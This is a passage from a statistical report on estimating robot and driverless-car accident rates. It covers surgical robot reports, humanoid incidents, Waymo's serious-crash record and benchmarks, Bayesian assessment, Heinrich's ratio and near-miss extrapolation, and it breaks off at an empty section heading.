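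A single total could also hide a shift in severity. Suppose a warehouse has 10 severe and 40 minor injuries a year before it buys robots, and 7 severe and 55 minor ones afterwards. Total injuries rose 24%, while severe injuries fell 30%. A manager deciding whether to buy robots needs both figures. Neither measures how often the robots malfunction, because the severe injuries that disappeared may have been back injuries from lifting, and the new minor ones may be strained wrists.

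### Surgery

Surgical robots have better accident data than factory robots in one respect, because someone has counted the operations. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of reports collected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013. It covers 10,624 reports from more than 1.75 million procedures, including 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths.

| Reports to the FDA | Number | Per million procedures |
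|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10,624 | About 6,100 |
| Injury or death | 1,535 | About 880 |
| Death | 144 | About 82 |

This is close to a real frequency–severity curve, with procedures as the exposure. The rate of reported deaths was roughly one in 12,000 procedures, with a range of 69 to 97 per million if we allow only for chance.

The larger uncertainty is how many of those deaths involved a malfunction. Malfunctions make up 76% of the reports, but their share of the deaths could be different. The malfunctions, injuries and deaths add up to 9,596, which is less than the total number of reports, so they may be separate categories. If they are, the 8,061 malfunctions are reports without an injury or death, and we can't tell from these figures how many of the 144 deaths began with a malfunction. A patient can also die from the illness, a surgeon's mistake or a complication that would have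 happened without a robot. If a malfunction caused one in ten of the reported deaths, the rate of deaths from malfunctions would be 8 per million procedures instead of 82.

Under-reporting affects the top row most, because a surgical team that restarts a frozen machine and finishes normally may never tell anyone, while a death during an operation leads to questions. The reports imply at least one malfunction in every 217 procedures. If teams reported only one malfunction in ten, the true rate would be about one in 22, and the curve would fall more steeply from malfunctions to deaths than the reports suggest.

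### Humanoid incidents in 2026

News reports in 2026 described several incidents with humanoids, many of them involving the G1, a robot of about 35 kg made by the Chinese company Unitree. These are some of the cases in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) and in Infobae, both of which rely heavily on viral videos:

| Incident | Reported harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| G1 in a clown wig kicked a child in the stomach in Xinjiang, China | No serious injury | Unclear |
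| G1 struck a man in the face | Bleeding | Fall, or attempt to stand up again |
| Dancing G1 turned and hit a child in the face with its arm | Not stated | Unexpected turn |
| Unitree robot kicked its operator in the groin | Not stated | Unclear |
| Robot in a Russian shop kicked and swung at a customer who had pushed it | Not stated | Unclear |
| Unidentified humanoid hit several workers | No serious injury | Unknown |

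Two of the six were probably malfunctions. Ta Nea reports that the G1 that struck the man in the face lost its balance and hit him as it fell. A social media post reproduced in the newspaper says instead that the robot kicked him while getting up, because it had been trained to do whatever it took to stand. If the post is right, this was a design insufficiency, since the training took no account of people nearby. The G1 that hit a child while dancing reportedly turned unexpectedly, though the organisers may also have let the audience stand too close.

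The other four could be malfunctions, misuse or performances. The kick in Xinjiang may have been a planned part of the show, or a person may have commanded it with a remote control. One viewer of the Russian video called it pure show. Infobae writes that software or calibration failures explain most documented incidents, but it cites no investigation of these four.

These videos cannot give an accident rate, because nobody publishes how many hours the robots operated. Six incidents would mean 60 per million hours if humanoids performed in public for 100,000 hours, but only 0.6 per million if they performed for 10 million. Operators of driverless taxis do publish their mileage.

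The videos are also a biased sample of accidents. People share clips that are funny or shocking, such as one of a robot in a clown wig kicking a child. Suppose that half of all kicks to children go viral, but only one in 1,000 bumped shins. Four kicks and 2,000 bumped shins would then produce two viral clips each, as if the two were equally common. The number of clips can also rise because more people film robots, even if the robots become safer. Reports about older robots were biased in the same way. Winfield and colleagues only knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall because the national press had reported it.

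Viral clips can still help engineers list situations to test, such as a child within reach of a kick or a bystander next to a robot that is trying to stand up. To get a rate, companies that rent out humanoids would have to log the robots' hours and every contact, including the harmless ones. If 50 robots each performed for 200 hours in a year and unintentionally touched somebody three times in total, the rate would be 300 contacts per million hours, with an uncertainty interval of about 60 to 880. That is imprecise, but a company could compare it with the next year's figure.

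## Put a limit on rare serious accidents from operating experience

With 24 contacts, the invented company could calculate a contact rate and an interval around it. But it may have had no serious injuries, which would make its observed rate of serious injury zero. The true rate cannot be zero, because a 60 kg machine that moves among people will eventually hurt one of them badly. The company can still calculate how high the true rate could be before a record with no serious injuries became implausible.

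### No accidents in n hours

If the robots cause serious injuries at a constant rate λ per hour, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of none in n hours as e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Suppose the fleet completes its first 2 million hours without a serious injury. The upper limit on the injury rate is 3 divided by 2 million hours, or 1.5 per million hours. A fleet with that rate would seriously injure an average of three people a year, but would have no serious injuries in one year out of 20.

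The same method works after an accident, with a higher limit:

| Serious injuries in 2 million hours | Expected number at the upper limit | Upper limit per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

These limits put the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while the intervals for contacts put 2.5% on each side. Splitting the 5% here too would raise the figure for a record with no serious accidents from 3.0 to 3.7.

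It is much harder to put a limit on the rate of deaths. The invented figures in the company's table give a predicted 0.021 deaths a year, or about one per 100 million hours. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take 300 million hours of operation without a death, which is 150 years for this fleet. If the true rate were one per 100 million hours, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of going that long without a death. A fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

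The limit applies only to the mix of situations the robots worked in, and only if the company hears about every serious injury. The calculation assumes a rate and gives the chance of getting the observed record, so a limit of 1.5 does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.5. Finding that probability also requires judging how plausible each rate was before seeing the record.

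Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Aviation authorities want a flight-control system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Showing that would take 342 years of running 1,000 copies day and night without a failure. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such rates for software, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if all you know about a program is that it has run for n hours without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing.

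### How many miles would prove a driverless car safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

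That is the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a rate to within 20%, and to show that driverless cars are 20% better than people:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
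| Estimate a rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The second row follows from the number of deaths required. For a 95% interval that extends 20% either way, one needs (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, and at the human rate these take 8.8 billion miles. The third row comes from

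n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the lower rate of the driverless cars. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Without the second number, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss the improvement half the time. The difference between the rates is in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

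Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that autonomous vehicles are safe through test driving alone. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

The problem is easier now, partly because Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, drives more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times as much as the imagined fleet of 100 cars. It also takes far fewer miles to demonstrate a large improvement than a small one. If driverless cars had a fifth of the death rate of human drivers, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they are safer, by an exact Poisson calculation. Waymo could drive that far in under three years.

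### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95% (94.82% before rounding). These figures imply that human drivers would have had 58 such crashes and that Waymo had three.

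The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, so chance alone cannot explain the difference. The same arithmetic gives the results for each city:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | 95% upper limit, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
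| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 13% |

Atlanta has had no serious crashes, but its record is too short to rule out a rate 1.5 times the human one. A smaller operator with 5 million driverless miles and a similar benchmark would be expected to have about one serious crash at the human rate, so a clean record would be compatible with nearly three times that rate.

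San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the expected crashes, because its benchmark is about four times Phoenix's. The overall result therefore depends heavily on whether the San Francisco benchmark is right.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. This raises the human rate, but it is correct because the mileage figures include both cars when two human drivers collide. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

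Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises its benchmark for all injuries to account for them. It does not adjust its benchmark for serious injuries. If any serious-injury crashes go unreported, that benchmark is too low and the 95% figure understates the improvement.

Other choices may favour Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day because its mileage data are annual averages. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the numbers might look less impressive beside new cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.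 Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference, at least for ordinary injuries, though the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

Outside researchers broadly agree with Waymo. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It first had to clean up the federal crash reports from Waymo, Cruise and other companies, because until 2025 they had to report incidents as trivial as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with its June results, that Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human crash rates. In 2024, when Waymo had driven 22 million miles, transportation experts told NBC Bay Area that it might be too early for definite conclusions. They were right about serious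 injuries, because human drivers would be expected to have only about five serious crashes over that distance.

The count of three is the least reliable number. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If the count missed one crash like this, the correct number would be four and the reduction would be 93%. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

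### Few of these crashes are malfunctions

Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. This makes sense for comparing its cars with human drivers, but it makes the crash rate a poor measure of malfunctions. *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports Waymo's account of a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles, in which a car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this one will count as a serious Waymo crash if the police record an incapacitating injury.

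Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, somebody ran into a moving Waymo. The other six fit none of these categories. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which may favour the company, but Waymo's statistics are consistent with its findings. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with a benchmark of 169. The benchmark counts both cars in a rear-end crash between two human drivers, so about half of the 169 were struck from behind. If Waymos never hit the car in front and other drivers hit them as often as they hit anyone else, we would expect roughly the 48% reduction observed.

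The upper limit for serious crashes from malfunctions is 1.1 per 100 million miles (3 / 271.3 million) if none of the three serious crashes involved a malfunction, and 2.9 if all three did. The benchmark for human drivers is 21 per 100 million miles from all causes.

The comparison also leaves out some accidents that malfunctions cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in the rain, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A Honda SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo malfunctioned by the report's definition, but the comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, which doesn't seem to have happened here. To estimate accidents from malfunctions,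 an analyst has to count crashes like this one too.

### The fatality rate is still open

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, explaining that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The serious category includes fatal crashes, so the comparison contains at most three fatal crashes. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance.

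| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no deaths in the count, the record can only show that Waymo's rate is no higher than roughly the national rate for human drivers. Any death in the count puts the limit clearly above the national rate. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate covers freeways, motorcycles and rural roads, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

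The 95% reduction would also apply to deaths if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, but we can't tell whether this is true from the mileage alone. The share may well be lower for Waymo because its cars are designed not to speed. But a rare malfunction at high speed could kill people without noticeably increasing the number of serious injuries.

### Use what is known before the test

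The 3/n rule uses only the operating record. A company usually knows more, such as how engineers verified the emergency braking and how similar systems performed. An analyst can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. The analyst assigns a probability to every possible accident rate before the test (the prior), then uses the results to calculate updated probabilities (the posterior). However, nobody can justify a complete prior, and the answer depends heavily on the prior when there are few or no accidents.

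*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of a prior distribution. The paper's main example has three steps.

1. **State the partial belief.** Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its engineering goal, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor has no view on how the remaining 10% is distributed.
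2. **Find the worst prior that fits the belief.** If the test produces no deaths, the worst case places the whole 90% exactly at the goal, where a clean record is least likely among the good rates. It places the 10% just above the human rate, where a clean record is most likely among the unacceptable ones.
3. **Calculate the posterior.** The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a car at the goal has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by 99/47, to about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

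An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the 3/n rule. With an initial confidence of 50%, the requirement is about 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure, and at 10% it rises to 476 million. The reduction therefore comes entirely from the initial confidence, so the 69 million miles are only as convincing as the evidence for the 90%.

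Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. That is reasonable for a part with a narrow task, but 90% confidence that a whole car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a strong belief to hold before the car has driven on a road. The invented delivery company's own figures predict about one hospital injury per million hours, so it has no grounds for 90% confidence in a rate 100 times lower.

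The method cannot support a claim that the rate of serious accidents is below the engineering goal, however many miles pass without one, because the assessor has not stated how the 90% probability is distributed below that goal.

After a single death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the claim that the car is no worse than human drivers, whereas the ordinary upper limit for one event requires 435 million. The death also changes which prior is worst. Under the new one, a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, with one death in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues allow. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so the death is strong evidence that the car did not meet its goal. If the lowest allowed rate were 1,000 times higher, the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles. An assessor who uses this method should therefore justify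 the lowest rate as carefully as the 90%.

### When the failure log lacks detail

The type of failure can matter as much as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks a driverless car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A coarse log records that it failed but not in which way.

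Suppose an assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. As long as the monitor never fails, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions with either log. But if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the detailed log requires about 10 trillion more to restore the assessor's confidence, while with the coarse log about a thousandth of that appears to be enough. This happens even though the assessor again uses the worst prior that fits their initial beliefs.

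The coarse log produces more confidence than the detailed log, even though it contains less information. A sceptic with the detailed log can suppose that a good monitor almost never misses a danger and that nearly all its rare failures are needless interventions, so one miss counts heavily against the monitor. A sceptic with the coarse log cannot make this argument, because the log does not show which type of failure occurred. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of error, a single failure of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later record can restore it.

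These extreme results come from extreme priors, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert the failures into crashes per mile. Their advice is still useful when the type of failure is unknown. The assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest confidence. Recording the type of each failure is easier, so the invented company's log should distinguish unnecessary stops from failures to stop for a person.

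### After a software update or in a new city

All these calculations assume that the accident rate stays constant, but companies keep changing their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, records that Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June 2026 to deal with freeway construction zones. By 29 June, every car that could drive without a human had the new software. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the new version can account for at most about 8 million of the 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have fewer than two serious crashes over that distance, so even if the new version had none, that alone would be almost no evidence of its safety.

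Discarding the other 263 million miles would be unreasonable, because an update for freeway construction zones leaves most of the car's behaviour on city streets unchanged. But counting them in full assumes that no update made the car worse. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, partly because smaller groups give less statistical power, and relies on a separate safety review before each release.

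A compromise is to look only at recent miles. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles and 94% fewer at about 220 million. Both figures imply three serious crashes, the same number as at 271 million. Waymo therefore seems to have had no serious crashes in the last 100 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 21. The upper limit for that period is about 14% of the human rate. This limit is slightly too low, because the period was chosen for having no serious crashes, and late police reports could still add one.

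Zhao and colleagues extend their method to updates and new cities. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, with the same 90% initial confidence as before. The number of further clean miles it needs in a second city depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for it:

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
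|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply to a new software version. A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles of driving because the record from the first city cannot reduce it. That record would look the same even if the car were unacceptable in the second city. At 80%, the requirement is higher than the 69 million miles for the first city, because the assessor began there with 90% confidence in a very ambitious goal and has only a weaker comparison for the second city.

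For example, Waymo's serious-crash record in Atlanta is too short to be informative, but its cars there have had 87% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark, compared with 84% fewer in Austin and 82% fewer across all cities. These figures are also evidence on Koopman's heavy tail. If new streets kept producing many dangerous situations that the cars could not handle, injury rates should be noticeably worse in the newer cities, and they are not. But the figures only cover injuries that are common enough to count, and remote staff help the cars in some unusual situations, so a heavy tail of very rare, deadly situations could still exist without showing up.

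A low limit is harder to establish with a smaller fleet. If the invented company updates its robots every month, each version operates for about 167,000 hours, and a month without a serious injury gives an upper limit of 18 per million hours instead of 1.5. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 per million hours and a bad update raises it to 2. The chance of a serious injury in the following month is only 28%, so the company would probably install the next update before the bad one had caused a serious injury.

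## Predict serious accidents from near misses and minor ones

Serious injuries are too rare to reveal a bad software update within a month, but in that time the invented fleet's robots touch people about 15 times and narrowly miss them many more times. If the company knew what share of these events end in serious injury, it could estimate the rate of serious injuries from a few weeks of records. The calculation for the imaginary vans in Berlin used such a share, one fatal collision per 3,000 near misses, but nobody had measured it.

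### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that the share of accidents that cause major injuries is roughly constant. For every accident with a major injury, he wrote, there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. He concluded that companies that prevented small accidents would have fewer large ones too. Safety managers often draw his ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

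The numbers behind the ratio are doubtful. According to *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises*, a study of Chinese foundries, they come from 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused death or major injury and 48,334 caused minor injuries. The last two figures add up to exactly 50,000, and 1,666 is a thirtieth of that, so somebody may have calculated them from the ratio instead of counting. Nobody can check, because the original files no longer exist. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Heinrich also changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Fred Manuele, who raised both objections, wanted to rid the safety profession of such figures, but he warns in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that a belief accepted without evidence is hard to dislodge.

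Later counts gave very different ratios. In 1966, Frank Bird found 10 minor injuries per serious one in 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. British workplaces in the mid-1990s had about 20 lesser injuries per major or fatal one, while a 1991 study of confined spaces found only 1.2. Gas that fills a tank, for example, is more likely to kill a worker than to bruise one. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes the 600 events at the bottom of Bird's triangle as unsafe acts, while other accounts call them near misses.

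The foundry study relied on the ratio anyway. It found one sand-casting explosion in China since 2001, assumed that there had also been 29 accidents with minor injuries and 300 without injury, and estimated a frequency of 0.00125 explosions a year. That figure equals 330 accidents divided by 24,000 foundries and 11 years, so 329 of the 330 accidents were apparently inferred from the ratio. It seems unlikely that Chinese foundries had 300 explosions that injured nobody.

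Minor accidents can still help predict serious ones. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, studied records from more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up on the same industry, reached a similar conclusion, with caveats. The triangle also implies that more severe incidents are better predictors, but Yorio and Moore's results on this depended on how they divided injuries into levels. Their incidents without injury were also much more serious than a robot brushing a coat, and included unplanned roof falls and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes.

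Minor incidents may predict deaths at a mine because bad management causes both. Preventing minor incidents would then reduce deaths only if it also removed the causes of the deaths. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found that minor and severe accidents had the same causes and another that found different ones. In 2010, Anderson and Denkl argued that deaths in the oil and gas industry had stopped falling because of the industry's attention to minor accidents.

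A manager of the invented fleet could make the same mistake. The fleet's robots malfunction about 200 times a year when people walk past in plain view and 200 times at doorways. If engineers eliminated the malfunctions in plain view, the total would halve. A manager who assumed a fixed ratio would expect hospital injuries to halve too, from 2.2 a year to 1.1, but they would fall only to 2, because malfunctions at doorways cause nearly all of them.

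### Waymo's ratio differs from that of human drivers

Waymo's figures allow a direct test of whether a ratio from human drivers applies to a robot. The percentages that Waymo publishes imply these numbers of crashes over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026:

| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Crashes that set off an airbag | 80 | 437 |
| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 |
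| Injury crashes per serious crash | 61 | 18 |
| Airbag crashes per serious crash | 27 | 7.5 |

The figure of 61 is imprecise because it is based on only three serious crashes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 300. But if one in 18 of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, as in the benchmark, we would expect about ten serious crashes, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%.

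The counting rules also differ. Waymo corrects the human rate of injury crashes for under-reporting, but not the rate of serious ones. Without the correction, human drivers would have about 12 injury crashes for each serious one, instead of 18. The true ratio is probably in between, because drivers are more likely to report serious crashes than minor ones. Waymo's own ratio may be too high, because Waymo counts any alleged injury but counts a serious injury only if the police report confirms it.

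Airbags are a useful check because Waymo corrects neither the airbag rate nor the serious-injury rate for human drivers. Waymo's ratio is again about 3.5 times the human one, so the correction for unreported injuries does not explain the difference, though this does not make the count of three more reliable.

This is probably because Waymo's cars have different kinds of crashes. Rear-end collisions make up 48% of their injury crashes, compared with 17% in the benchmark. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 8%, compared with 39%. Rear-end collisions in slow traffic are usually mild, whereas vehicles that cross paths at an intersection can hit each other side-on at speed. Even among human drivers, the ratio varies from about 17 in San Francisco and Los Angeles to 29 in the Atlanta area.

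An analyst who applied the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict ten serious crashes instead of three. For another robot, the ratio could predict too few. A warehouse vehicle that slows down for every doubtful shape might rarely bump anyone, yet drive at full speed into a person its sensors miss. Multiplying its few minor accidents by a human ratio would make it look much safer than it is.

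### Extrapolate from near misses to contact

Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate the share of near misses that end in contact without borrowing a ratio. Engineers have long used it to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record. For robots, analysts measure how much rarer near misses become as they get closer to contact, then extend that pattern to contact itself.

The analyst first chooses a measure of how close an encounter came to a collision. The usual one is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A robot 1 metre from a person and approaching at 2 m/s has a time to collision of 0.5 seconds. The analyst records the smallest value in each encounter, with zero meaning contact.

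*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources and concludes that no single measure suits every situation. The simple version of time to collision works when one vehicle follows another, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. For pedestrians, analysts often use the time between one person or vehicle leaving a spot and the other arriving there, but they can calculate it only after the event.

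Next, the analyst sets a threshold, such as 1 second, and treats every encounter below it as a near miss. If the threshold is too high, the data will consist mostly of ordinary encounters that are little help in predicting collisions, but if it is too low, too few near misses will remain. To check the choice, analysts usually lower the threshold step by step until the shape of the fitted curve stops changing.

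For a strict enough threshold, and under broad conditions, the near misses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If y is how far a near miss goes beyond the threshold, the chance that it goes further than y is

P = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how far near misses typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly they become rarer with distance. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so about 37% of the near misses that reach any given distance beyond the threshold go at least σ further. When ξ is positive, near misses become rarer more slowly. When ξ is negative, none can go more than σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold.

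Suppose the invented company sets its threshold at 1 second and finds a scale of 0.2 seconds. Contact is then five scale units beyond the threshold, and the chance of contact depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Near misses that go two scale units beyond the threshold | Chance of contact per near miss | Contacts per 10,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 11% | 0.001 | 10 |
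| 0 | 14% | 0.007 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.017 | 173 |

The values in the three lower rows differ by a factor of 1.5 at two scale units but by a factor of 18 at contact. A small sample is not enough to distinguish between the rows. If the true shape is zero, the chance of contact estimated from 100 near misses is uncertain by a factor of about six in either direction. With 10,000 near misses, the sampling uncertainty falls to about 20%.

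If the fleet has 10,000 near misses a year, the company can compare the last column with the 180 contacts a year it estimated from its bumper sensors. A shape of 0.1 would fit that estimate well, but if the shape is −0.1, the method misses most contacts and the company should not trust it for rarer events either.

Contact does not always cause serious injury. A robot moving at 0.2 m/s and one moving at 2 m/s can have the same time to collision, but only the faster one is likely to hurt anyone badly. The company therefore also needs the probable impact speed in each near miss and the chance of injury at that speed.

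### Compare the predictions with recorded crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested such predictions against police records for five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the near misses instead of observing them, using a program that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. For each junction, they simulated one hour of morning rush-hour traffic five times. They then fitted the curve both to each run separately, averaging the predictions, and to all five runs combined. These are the results for four of the junctions, in crashes a year:

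| Junction | Recorded, 2021–2023 | 95% interval for the recorded rate | Predicted, runs fitted separately | Predicted, runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08 to 2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15 to 5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01 to 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

With separate fits, the predictions for all five junctions fell within the intervals, and the average error was 0.61 crashes a year. Combining the runs reduced the average error slightly, to 0.56 crashes a year, but only three of the predictions fell within the intervals.

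This is weaker support than it seems. The five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide enough to include many wrong predictions. Guessing one crash a year at every junction would have given an average error of 0.53, though that guess requires knowing roughly how many crashes such junctions have. At junction b, two ways of fitting the same near misses gave predictions that differed by a factor of about 180. The shape was also unstable, ranging from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five runs at junction c. That range is nearly twice as wide as the one from −0.1 to 0.1, which changed the invented fleet's result by a factor of 18.

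The yearly totals are also a problem because the printed formula multiplies the chance of contact by the number of observation periods in a year but leaves out how many near misses occur in each period. At junction d, the values for the combined runs imply about one contact in 280 near misses. At that rate, even one near miss an hour would produce about 30 crashes a year, but the predicted total is 2.11. One an hour would also give only five near misses in five hours, far too few to fit the curve. The formula also treats every hour of the year as rush hour. If Liu and colleagues used the printed formula to calculate their totals, the agreement with the police records is largely a coincidence.

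In 2018, according to Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues successfully predicted crash frequencies at ten intersections from near misses in a simpler simulator. Wang's team had first adjusted the simulator to match recorded traffic at those intersections. When Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of simulator with its default settings, every prediction was either zero or statistically invalid.

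Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used real near misses that self-driving cars recorded at 28 sites along a Miami boulevard, including close approaches to kerbs as well as to other vehicles. Their model scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it estimates the chance that time to collision falls below a critical value, not the chance of a crash. The score also measures only how well the model ranks situations by risk, so a model that overstated every risk tenfold could still score 1.

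### Measurement errors near contact

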